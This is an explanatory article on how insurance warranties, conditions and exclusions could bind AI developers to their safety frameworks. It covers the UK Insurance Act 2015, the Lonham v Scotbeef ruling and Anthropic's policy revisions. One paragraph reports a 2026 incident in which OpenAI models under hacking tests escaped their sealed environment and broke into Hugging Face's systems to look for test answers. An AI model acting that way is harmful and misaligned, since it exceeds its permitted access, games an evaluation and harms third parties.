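# Breach of insurance warranties and conditions when an insured weakens its AI safety practices

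## How can an AI developer's insurance depend on its safety practices?

An insurance warranty is a promise by a policyholder on which its cover depends. Shipowners and factory owners have for centuries promised, for example, that a vessel will sail by a certain date or that a watchman will stay on the premises at night. If the policyholder breaks the promise, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim. In some legal systems, this is true even if the breach did not contribute to the loss. Policies also contain conditions, which can have a similar effect.

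Companies that develop AI models buy insurance, and an insurer could write a developer's safety commitments into the policy. Developers revise those commitments, though, and may drop one that comes to look expensive or out of date. If someone then suffers harm, the insurer, the developer and the injured person all need to know whether the policy still provides cover. That depends on the policy's wording and the law that governs it, which is chiefly the Insurance Act 2015 in the United Kingdom and rules that vary by state in the United States.

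### Safety frameworks and the policy year

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, which safeguards it applies and when it would hold back a model. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework describes tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, sets a level of ability at which extra protections apply, and explains how the developer decides whether to release a model.

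Keeping to such a policy can cost money. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that it may delay, restrict or abandon a release if its evaluations show a need for more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

The developer writes the framework and can rewrite it, as Anthropic has done several times. A developer weakens its framework when it removes, dilutes or stops following a commitment, and it can stop following one without changing the published text. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but allows them to revise it if they publish the new version with their reasons. An insurer that wants a particular safeguard to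 stay in place for the year therefore has to negotiate for it.

The insurer usually fixes the premium at the start, but the developer keeps changing the risk. A developer may release several models in a year, each with abilities that nobody had measured when the policy began. The developer also knows far more about its models than the insurer does. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies this gap in knowledge as the most basic reason insurers struggle to cover generative AI. The gap invites adverse selection, in which the companies with the riskiest systems are the most eager to buy cover. It also invites moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured because someone else will pay. The gap is wide for the most advanced models. The reinsurance broker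 Gallagher Re, in an analysis that CSIS cites, concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and worn-out benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Insurers can address moral hazard by having the policyholder promise how it will behave during the policy year. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists other methods they use alongside such promises: lower premiums for safer practice, audits, direct monitoring, and refusal of claims when the policyholder has violated the contract. Trout also argues that AI developers start with too little reason to take care. They are racing for a very large market, they bear the full cost of safety research that also benefits competitors, and a big enough accident would bankrupt them before they had paid for all the damage. Sceptics reply that insurance itself encourages carelessness by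 reducing the policyholder's losses, and that the insurer's controls only undo this effect. Trout accepts the danger but finds that insurance can still reduce harm on balance where the policyholder previously had too little reason to take care. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover, though the research came before the job and the company did not fund it.

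Cyber insurance shows why checking safety practices only at the start of a policy may not be enough. Cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires in which policyholders described their own security. As Trout recounts, many now scan policyholders' systems continuously and require particular controls, such as multi-factor authentication. An insurer can scan a network from outside, but it has no comparable way to check whether an AI developer still runs its safety tests, so it must rely more on promises and on reports from people with access.

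An incident in July 2026 illustrates the kind of losses involved. OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safety guardrails switched off. According to CSIS, the models found an unknown flaw in the software that contained them, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full log of the models' actions and $100m worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI has not agreed. An insurer that had priced a developer's policy based on its containment rules would want the developer to follow those rules in every test throughout the policy period.

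However, the insurer's interest is narrower than the public's. It pays for legal liability, which does not always match the harm done. Trout concedes that lawyers are sometimes a better investment for a liability insurer than safety is, and cites cyber cases in which lawyers kept investigators' findings from the policyholder to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The insurer's losses also stop at the policy limit. An insurer with $300m at stake loses the same amount in a $300m accident as in a $30bn one, so it has little reason to pay for safeguards that would only make a very large accident smaller. It would probably pick only the commitments in the framework that affect the claims it expects.

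### Four ways to write a safeguard into a policy

Suppose a developer has an outside reviewer test each model before release, and the insurer considers this important. The contract can address this testing in several ways, and the consequences of stopping the tests depend greatly on which one it uses.

The developer may describe the practice when it applies for cover, for example by stating that "an outside reviewer tested our last three models before release". This is a representation, meaning a statement made to the insurer before the contract. In UK commercial insurance, the legal test is whether it formed part of a fair presentation of the risk. A representation like this concerns the facts at the time it is made, so if it was true then, dismissing the reviewer four months later does not make it false.

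To hold the insured to safety practices after the policy begins, the insurer needs a term in the policy itself. The policy might include a warranty that "the insured will have an outside reviewer test every model before release during the policy period". Lawyers call this a future warranty because it concerns conduct still to come. In a shop, a warranty is a seller's guarantee, and a buyer whose product is faulty can claim a repair or compensation. But when a policyholder breaks an insurance warranty, the insurer normally wants to be freed from its duty to pay claims rather than to receive compensation.

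A condition precedent is a term that the developer must meet before the insurer is liable, either at all or for a particular claim. The insurer might agree to start cover only once it has received the outside reviewer's report on every model already on sale. Or it might agree to pay for harm from a model only if the developer hands over the reviewer's report on that model within thirty days of making a claim. A developer that did all the testing but sent the report late might then not be paid.

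An exclusion removes a class of loss from the cover from the start, such as "loss arising from any model that no outside reviewer tested before release". The developer has not promised to avoid such releases, so it can release an untested model without breaking a term, but it bears the resulting losses itself. Its cover for other losses continues.

The same decision to stop outside testing might therefore have no effect on a representation, end cover for one class of loss under an exclusion, or put the whole policy in doubt under a warranty. Drafters do not always choose clearly between these forms, and a court may classify a clause by what it does rather than by its label.

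### Avoidance, discharge and suspension

When a breach affects the cover as a whole, the insurer's position can change in more than one way. In a simple example, a factory has a one-year fire policy that starts in January and includes a warranty that its sprinklers will work. The sprinklers fail in March and the owner repairs them in May. There are fires in February, April and November.

Avoidance means treating the policy as if it had never existed. The insurer owes nothing for any of the three fires, and if it has already paid for the February fire, it can ask for the money back. Discharge permanently ends the insurer's liability from the moment of breach, but earlier losses stay covered. The insurer pays for the February fire but not for those in April and November, even though the sprinklers were working again by November. Suspension stops cover only until the breach is remedied, so the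 insurer pays for the February and November fires but not for the April one.

Avoidance usually follows from inaccurate or incomplete information the policyholder gave the insurer before the contract, while discharge and suspension follow from a broken warranty. Parliament replaced discharge, the old English rule for warranties, with suspension in the 2015 Act. If an exclusion applies or a condition on a single claim is unmet, the insurer declines only that claim and the policy continues.

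Timing also matters because different events trigger different liability policies. An occurrence policy (British insurers often say "losses occurring") covers harm that happens during the policy period, even if the victim sues years later. A claims-made policy covers claims made during the period, even if the harm happened earlier, though such policies often exclude harm before a set date. Suppose someone misuses a model in 2026 and the victim sues in 2028. With occurrence cover, the 2026 policy would apply, along with whatever the developer promised for that year. With claims-made cover, the 2028 policy would apply, and it may refer to a quite different version of the framework.

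### What cover AI developers have

Little is public about the insurance of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The best-known figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. CSIS still relied on that figure in 2026, and no newer one appears to be public. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity (capital that insurers are willing to put at risk) for the providers of such models.

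OpenAI's reported insurance limit of $300m is small compared with the claims an AI developer can face. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn, five times that limit, to settle a single copyright case. CSIS describes the money as coming from the company's own balance sheet. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it.

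Anthropic itself drew attention to the shortage in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. A company must file this document with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to EconoTimes, the company also doubted insurers' expertise. Anthropic said its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

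Lawyers draft such warnings broadly to protect a company from investors who might later complain that they weren't warned, so the passage doesn't measure any shortfall. But it is consistent with what Kalinich said from the other side of the insurance market.

Other providers offer smaller amounts of cover, while more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. According to CSIS, specialist AI products cover at most $25m to $50m per policyholder. Armilla AI sells up to $25m of cover against inaccurate or underperforming AI, and AIUC sells up to $50m. Testudo launched a claims-made product in January 2026 for companies that use generative AI, but not those that build the leading models. AXA XL offers a cyber policy extension for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. It covers the poisoning of training data, infringement of usage rights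 and violations of the EU's AI Act.

Some developers may get little of their cover from outside insurers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives, which are subsidiaries that a company funds to insure itself. A safety warranty given to a captive would have little force, since the developer would be making the promise to a company it owns. Trout says more generally that pure captives are not independent enough to act as a check. But captives often pass some of their risk to reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, and a reinsurer could ask for the same warranty and enforce it.

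### Whether any policy does this already

No insurer or frontier developer appears to have published a policy wording that makes cover depend on following a safety framework. This is weak evidence that no such terms exist, because large commercial policies are private, the parties negotiate many of them clause by clause, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have disclosed the conditions on which its insurers agreed to cover it.

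The closest public example is Beazley, a specialist insurer whose underwriters, according to CSIS, now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Answers to such questions are representations, unless the policy makes them promises about the coming year. Under Munich Re's aiSure product, by contrast, the insurer and customer agree on an error rate or level of accuracy for a particular AI system, and Munich Re pays when the system does worse. Poor performance is therefore the insured event rather than a reason for the customer to lose cover.

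Some proposals go further than current practice. Trout wants insurers to require adherence to a robust safety and security standard before they issue a policy, and wants AI companies to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist develop the idea in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), in which the mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, in AI Frontiers, takes car insurance as its model, which nearly every US state makes compulsory. Car insurers pay for crashes and so have reason to price the risk accurately, which leads them to fund an institute that rates how well cars protect pedestrians. The article proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability cover so that their insurers have the same incentive.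 The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance, modelled on that for nuclear power.

All of this depends on what an insurer may do when a developer falls short. Trout gives gross negligence and recklessness as examples of conduct that lets an insurer refuse a claim. A developer that drops a commitment may have broken a promise in its insurance policy without being grossly negligent or reckless. For example, it may have changed its framework openly, after discussion, because it thought a test had stopped being useful.

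### A worked example

A fictional developer has a one-year liability policy that starts on 1 January. The policy covers losses that occur during the year, with a limit of $200m and no deductible (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays itself). The developer warrants that it will keep version 4 of its safety framework in force and have an outside reviewer test every model before release.

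| Date | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The policy begins, with version 4 in force | |
| 15 March | Loss 1 occurs | $20m |
| 1 April | The developer adopts version 5, which drops the outside review | |
| 1 May | It releases Model A without outside review | |
| 10 June | Loss 2: a breach of the billing system, which involves no model | $50m |
| 20 June | Loss 3: misuse of Model A | $80m |
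| 1 August | The developer restores the review commitment | |
| 15 August | By this date an outside reviewer has tested Model A and the developer has repaired it | |
| 1 October | Loss 4: harm from an intrusion that someone made in June with Model A | $40m |
| 1 November | Loss 5: harm from Model B, which had a proper outside review | $10m |

The five losses total $200m, which equals the policy limit, so the limit never reduces a payment. No policy term other than the warranty could prevent payment of any of the claims. In loss 4, the intruder acted in June, while Model A was on the market without a review, but the victim suffered the $40m of harm on 1 October, about six weeks after the repair.

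## When does changing a safety framework break the promise to the insurer?

The developer in the worked example broke its warranty on 1 April, when it replaced version 4 of its framework, and again on 1 May, when it released Model A without an outside review. A loss on 20 April would have come after the first breach but before the second. If the policy had contained only the promise of outside review, the developer would not have been in breach until 1 May.

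Whether a change to a framework is a breach depends on what the developer promised. Small differences in wording can move the date of the breach by weeks, or mean that there is no breach.

### Four ways to word the obligation

The strictest wording ties the developer to a fixed text: "the insured will keep in force and follow version 4 of its safety framework, as declared to the insurer". The developer then breaches the promise on the day a weaker version takes effect. If it publishes a weaker version 5 on 20 March but brings it into effect on 1 April, the breach dates from 1 April, because version 4 stays in force until then. Without the words "and follow", the promise would cover only the text, and a developer that left the text alone but stopped the outside tests could argue that it had kept its word.

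A developer will probably prefer to promise that it will follow its framework "as amended from time to time". It can then publish a weaker version and act on it without breach, because it is still following the current framework. It breaks the promise only if it departs from the current text, either by acting on a change before the change takes effect or by weakening its practices without amending the framework. The insurer can take published changes into account at renewal, but it has no control over the risk in the current year. It could regain control by requiring its written consent to any amendment, which would bring the clause close to the fixed-text wording.

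An amendment might also not count if the developer ignored its own amendment procedure. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The company updates the public text before the changes take effect. If a developer with a procedure like this amended its framework without board approval, its insurer could argue that the old version still applied.

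The insurer can instead name specific safeguards without referring to the framework, as in "the insured will have an outside reviewer test every model before release". The developer breaks this promise on 1 May, when it releases Model A without that test, rather than when it adopts version 5, whether or not it announced the change. The date of breach depends on how the promise describes the safeguard. If the test is due "before release", the developer breaks the promise only by releasing the model untested, even if it dismissed the reviewer weeks earlier. If it promised to keep a filter running, it breaks the promise as soon as it switches the filter off.

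Naming a safeguard by the developer's own label is risky, because the developer can redefine the label. Anthropic calls one set of protections the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders from the threats it covered. From 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, because Anthropic judged that the dangers in question did not call for protection against either group. An insurer whose policy required "ASL-3 security" without defining it might have had a weaker promise after that date than before it.

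Finally, the developer may promise only to "take reasonable steps to follow the framework". This is a promise about effort, so an honest slip is not a breach. Deliberately ignoring the framework is a breach, which may start before the release, for instance on the day the developer cancels the reviewer's contract. Publishing a weaker version is harder to classify. If "the framework" means version 4, a developer that replaces it has arguably stopped trying to follow it. If it means whichever version is current, the developer only has to take reasonable steps to follow the weaker one.

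The table applies the four wordings to the worked example. The last column shows the result if the developer instead leaves version 4 in place and deliberately releases Model A without a review.

| Promise | Adopts version 5 on 1 April | Releases Model A unreviewed on 1 May, under version 5 | Releases Model A unreviewed on 1 May, with version 4 unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in force and follow version 4 | Breach from 1 April | Already in breach | Breach from 1 May |
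| Follow the framework as amended | No breach | No breach | Breach from 1 May |
| Have every model tested before release | No breach | Breach from 1 May | Breach from 1 May |
| Take reasonable steps to follow version 4 | Arguable | Breach by 1 May | Breach by 1 May |

If the developer had promised only to follow its framework as amended, it would not have broken that promise by adopting version 5 and releasing Model A under it, and the insurer would owe the full $200m.

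### The warehouse firm's promise in *Lonham v Scotbeef*

No court appears to have ruled on an insurance promise to follow an AI safety framework. The nearest English authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Lonham Group Limited v Scotbeef Limited & Anor* (2025), which concerned frozen meat. A warehouse firm had promised its insurer that it would trade only on terms it had declared, and the judges had to decide what kind of promise that was.

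D&S Storage ran chilled and frozen warehouses. Lonham had insured D&S's liability to customers since 2016. The policy in dispute began on 30 June 2019 at a premium of £1,975, which Lonham had calculated from what D&S told it about its contracts. D&S had declared that it traded on the standard terms of the Food Storage and Distribution Federation (FSDF), a trade association. Those terms limited its liability to £250 per tonne and gave customers nine months to bring a claim.

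D&S began storing meat for Scotbeef, a meat producer, in February 2017, without a written contract. In October 2019 six pallets came back mouldy. The following April an inspection found the same damage in another 102,355kg, which was unfit for people or animals to eat. Scotbeef claimed £395,588. If the FSDF limit had applied, D&S would have owed only about £25,600 for the meat found in April. But the trial judge held that the FSDF terms were never part of the contract. From February to October 2019, D&S had done nothing to include them except refer to them vaguely on one invoice. D&S went into liquidation, and Scotbeef pursued Lonham directly, as a 2010 statute allows.

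Lonham refused to pay, relying on a clause headed "Duty of Assured" that listed five conditions precedent. Three of them dealt with trading terms. Sub-clause (i) required that D&S "makes a full declaration of all current trading conditions at inception". Under sub-clause (ii), D&S had to show that it "continuously trades under the conditions declared and approved by Underwriters in writing". Sub-clause (iii) required it to "take all reasonable and practicable steps" to put its terms into every contract it made. Elsewhere, the policy allowed Lonham to reject a claim entirely if D&S breached a condition precedent.

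In the High Court's *Scotbeef Limited v D&S Storage Limited & Anor* (2024), the trial judge read the three sub-clauses together. She treated sub-clause (i) as a representation because it was about facts that existed when the policy began, and then treated the other two the same way. The rules on fair presentation therefore applied. Under those rules, an insurer can escape the whole contract after an innocent misstatement only by proving that it would otherwise have refused to insure at all. D&S had honestly believed that the FSDF terms applied, and Lonham could not prove that it would have refused, so the judge ordered Lonham to pay. She also held that Lonham had not done enough to draw D&S's attention to the sub-clauses, and that their effect was unclear.

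All three appeal judges disagreed. Lord Justice Fraser, who gave the judgment, thought it a mistake to assume that the sub-clauses must all be representations or all be warranties, since they dealt with different times. Sub-clause (i) was a representation because it described D&S's existing contracts on the first day of the policy and gave Lonham information for its decision to insure. Sub-clause (ii), with its words "continuously trades", was about how D&S would run its business from that day on, with old and new customers. Sub-clause (iii) used the future tense ("shall take") and concerned contracts that D&S had yet to make. Both were future warranties, and they were also conditions precedent simply because the policy called them that.

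D&S was in breach when the meat spoiled and had not put it right, so Lonham owed nothing. The court also rejected an argument that the sub-clauses unfairly took away D&S's protection under the 2015 Act, because the Act itself relieved Lonham of liability.

Scotbeef also objected that if D&S already had a contract on undeclared terms when the policy began, it would breach sub-clause (ii) one second later. Lord Justice Fraser answered that this could happen only if D&S had already given an inaccurate declaration under sub-clause (i). He added that sub-clause (ii) did not force D&S to renegotiate old contracts. It worked more like an exclusion, leaving D&S without cover if it kept trading on terms that Lonham had not approved.

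The classification decided the case. D&S's mistake about its terms was both an innocent misstatement and a breach of a future warranty. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright thinks that if Lonham could have relied only on the misstatement, the policy would have continued on amended terms, probably with a different premium, and Lonham would have had to pay.

Buckingham and Proctor, in *Court of Appeal landmark decision on the application of the Insurance Act*, describe the ruling as the first guidance on the relevant parts of the 2015 Act. They were Lonham's barristers, but the court itself noted that no earlier appeal had dealt with these points. The ruling still seems to be good law. In January 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *Scotbeef* (2026) reported it without mentioning any further appeal, and no later judgment is known to depart from it.

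### From trading terms to safety frameworks

An AI insurer could copy this structure. The developer would declare its current framework at the start, promise to operate continuously under the framework "declared and approved by the insurer in writing", and promise to take reasonable steps to make its contractors follow it too. Under the reasoning in *Scotbeef*, the declaration would be a representation and the two promises would be future warranties. In the worked example, the developer would break the first promise on 1 April, when it began operating under a version the insurer had not approved. If it had already stopped the outside reviews before the policy began, it would be in breach from the first day, even if its insurance manager had filled in the form honestly.

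The insurer could not get the same result by attaching the whole proposal form to the policy and declaring every statement in it a warranty, because the 2015 Act bans this for representations. Textbooks quoted in the judgment differ on how far the ban goes. *Chitty on Contracts* suggests that insurers can still write specific warranties about existing facts, but according to *Colinvaux's Law of Insurance*, the Act is designed to prohibit them. Lonham avoided the problem because its sub-clauses were promises about the future from the start.

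A developer can still change its framework when the policy requires the insurer's approval. D&S first declared the terms of a different trade association, with a limit of £100 per tonne. It later moved to the FSDF terms, which exposed Lonham to larger claims, and Lonham recorded the new terms in the policy. A developer that wants to revise its framework mid-year can ask its insurer in the same way, and an approved change is no breach.

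*Scotbeef* also gives some guidance on reasonable steps. Sub-clause (iii) protected D&S if it had taken all reasonable steps to include its terms in a new contract but failed. The Court of Appeal gave the example of a large new customer that refused those terms. D&S could accept the business, but Lonham would cover the contract only if D&S had met its obligations under the policy. A developer that skips a review because a rival is about to launch has also made a business decision, and an insurer could argue that commercial pressure does not make skipping the review a reasonable step. If a reviewer left out part of a test without telling the developer, the developer would look more like a warehouse firm that had tried to include its terms and failed.

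The comparison has limits. A judge could tell from the invoices whether the FSDF terms formed part of a contract, but few commitments in a safety framework are so clear-cut. The policy also labelled the sub-clauses as conditions precedent and stated the consequences of a breach, and a court might treat a less explicit clause differently.

D&S also had no power to rewrite the FSDF terms, whereas a developer writes its own framework and usually reserves the right to change it. The developer could argue that the insurer approved a document containing that right, so a properly made revision follows the framework. The insurer would answer that it had approved a particular text. The judgment gives the insurer some support, since Lord Justice Fraser took D&S to have promised to trade on conditions "that the insurer knows about and has agreed", but he was not dealing with terms that D&S could amend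 by itself. An insurer can avoid the dispute by putting the framework's version number and date in the clause.

### Anthropic's revisions as a test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of these wordings because the company has revised it often and keeps a changelog.

| Version | In effect from | A main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible thresholds and less prescriptive testing |
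| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, which drops the pause commitment |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews |
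| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Changes who sees unredacted reports and what the company says about redactions |

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. Suppose a policy had started on 1 January 2026 and the insurer had approved version 2.2 as the declared framework. If the company had promised to keep that version in force, it would have been in breach from 24 February, and it would have made four more revisions by July. If it had promised to follow the framework as amended, none of the five new versions would have been a breach.

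The fixed wording could also make trivial edits a breach. English law has traditionally required exact compliance with a warranty. In a 1786 case that the Court of Appeal recounts, a shipowner had promised to sail from Liverpool with 50 hands but left with 46. The ship picked up six more in Anglesey and was later lost while fully crewed, but the insurer did not have to pay. The 2015 Act changed the consequences of a breach but kept the rule of exact compliance. Anthropic corrected typing errors in version 3.4, and even that would breach a promise to keep an earlier text in force if the promise were read literally. A sensible clause would allow corrections that do not change the substance.

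The most disputed change is to the pause commitment. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised the public that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Under that version, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, the company would first look for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It would also pause the training of any model that proved at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

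Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals that Anthropic called "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with promises that depend on its competitors. Under version 3.4, it will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safeguards, provided there is strong evidence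 that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

In the new policy, Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. In a post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) attributed it to a combination of three factors: it was often unclear whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for later models would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

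In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund reply that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, which might have pushed governments and competitors to act. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat without adding the new reports, and they think that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Even so, they accept that the collective action problem is real and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

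Anthropic may have had good reasons for the rewrite, but a company that has promised its insurer to keep version 2.2 in force breaks that promise by replacing it, whatever its reasons. The reasons matter more if the company promised only to take reasonable steps.

A promise to follow version 2.2 would not have guaranteed a pause either. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and the second extended the exception to competitors generally. An insurer that read only the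 summary of version 2.2 would have overestimated what the promise guaranteed.

OpenAI has a similar provision. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A developer with a provision like this can reduce its safeguards during the policy year without changing its framework, and if it meets the conditions, it has still followed the framework. The reduction would not breach even the strictest of the four wordings. To make it a breach, the insurer would have to name the safeguard in the policy or state there that the exception does not apply.

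### Vague aims and mixed changes

A court applying a warranty has to be able to tell whether and when the policyholder broke it. Many statements in safety frameworks are too vague for that. In version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic writes that it will "broadly expect to lead the industry" in reducing risk, and that it will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. If Anthropic fell behind its rivals over a year, nobody could name the day it broke either statement. Such promises would commit a developer to little, and an insurer could seldom rely on them.

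Some promises let a company either keep a safeguard or disclose that it has changed. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. When it describes a safeguard in one of them, it undertakes either to keep its practice in line with the description or to report noteworthy departures. A company could therefore drop the safeguard, say so in the next report and still keep this promise. Other commitments in the same document would work better in an insurance policy because an insurer can check them. Anthropic undertakes to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to share final, unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. However, these are promises about disclosure and would not stop a dangerous release.

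Developers often promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain threshold of ability, but it may be impossible to tell when that happens. Anthropic admits that some of its models clearly approached its thresholds while it remained unsure whether they had passed them. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. If the duty to strengthen safeguards begins when a model "reaches" the threshold, the insurer may be unable to prove that the duty ever began.

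Version 2.2 contained a partial solution: if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. A warranty written this way would require stronger safeguards unless the developer had completed an assessment showing that they were unnecessary. The insurer could then check whether the assessment existed on the day of release, though the two sides might still argue about its quality.

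A general promise that the developer "will not weaken its framework" may be hard to apply, because a single revision often strengthens one safeguard and weakens another. Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment but introduced regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases. Williams and Freund point out that it left every existing safeguard in place and weakened only commitments about future ones. The revision would not have breached a warranty that the developer would maintain its current protections, but it might have breached one that it would adopt stronger security for later models.

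In version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance and instead set a minimum of 200 employees who must receive them. The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from the public version. Fewer employees can now check the full report, but outsiders know more about what is missing. Whether this weakens the framework depends on which check the insurer values more.

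Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows how difficult the comparison can be. Version 3.0 set it at models that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The revision of May 2026 requires more of the model, which must now be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts, but less of the weapons, which now need only the potential to match the consequences of COVID-19. A model that gives a team substantial help with an extremely destructive weapon, without replacing an expert, might have crossed only the old threshold. A model that could replace an expert on a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 might cross only the new one.

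Changing a definition can also change a promise whose wording stays the same. Anthropic's commitments to delay development apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines by its threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, a model met that threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set two tests, either of which was enough. The company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubled for reasons plausibly connected to automated research. In July Anthropic made the second test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress seen without significant help from AI, and further acceleration must be likely, not just possible. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement,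 which had proved difficult to define. For an insurer relying on the promise to delay, the change means that the promise may take effect later or not at all.

An insurer that wants certainty would do better to have the developer promise to maintain a few specific safeguards rather than the whole framework. The insurer could choose safeguards that affect the claims it expects, copy their definitions into the policy as they stand on the first day, and require the developer to get the insurer's written consent before changing any of them. The developer could then revise the rest of the framework as often as it liked without putting its cover at risk.

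## What happens to cover under the UK Insurance Act 2015 after a breach?

Before the 2015 Act, a developer that broke its warranty on 1 April would have lost its cover for the rest of the year, even if it had restored the outside reviews the next day. The rule goes back to Lord Mansfield, whose rulings as a judge in the late eighteenth century founded English warranty law. The classic case is *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786), about the ship that left Liverpool with 46 hands instead of the promised 50.

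The promise made sense because the ship was bound for the West Indies and a large crew could fight off pirates. The ship was short-handed for only about six hours, in fairly safe waters, before six more men came aboard in Anglesey. When it was captured off the coast of Africa, it had two more men than the warranty required. But the owner had to comply exactly, and the breach had permanently ended the insurer's liability.

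Parliament put this rule into the Marine Insurance Act 1906, and the courts applied it to other kinds of insurance. The rule applied even if the broken promise had no effect on the risk, or the policyholder had fixed the breach before the loss. One breach also ended cover for every kind of loss, so a firm that installed the wrong burglar alarm could lose its flood cover. The firm might still owe the premium.

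### Why the Law Commissions recommended change

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, set out the case for reform in *Insurance Contract Law* (2014). They objected that an insurer could refuse a claim over a trivial mistake, even one the policyholder had already corrected. Many business customers did not understand what they had agreed to. Few expected that breaching a "warranty", which in other contracts leads only to compensation, could put all their cover at risk.

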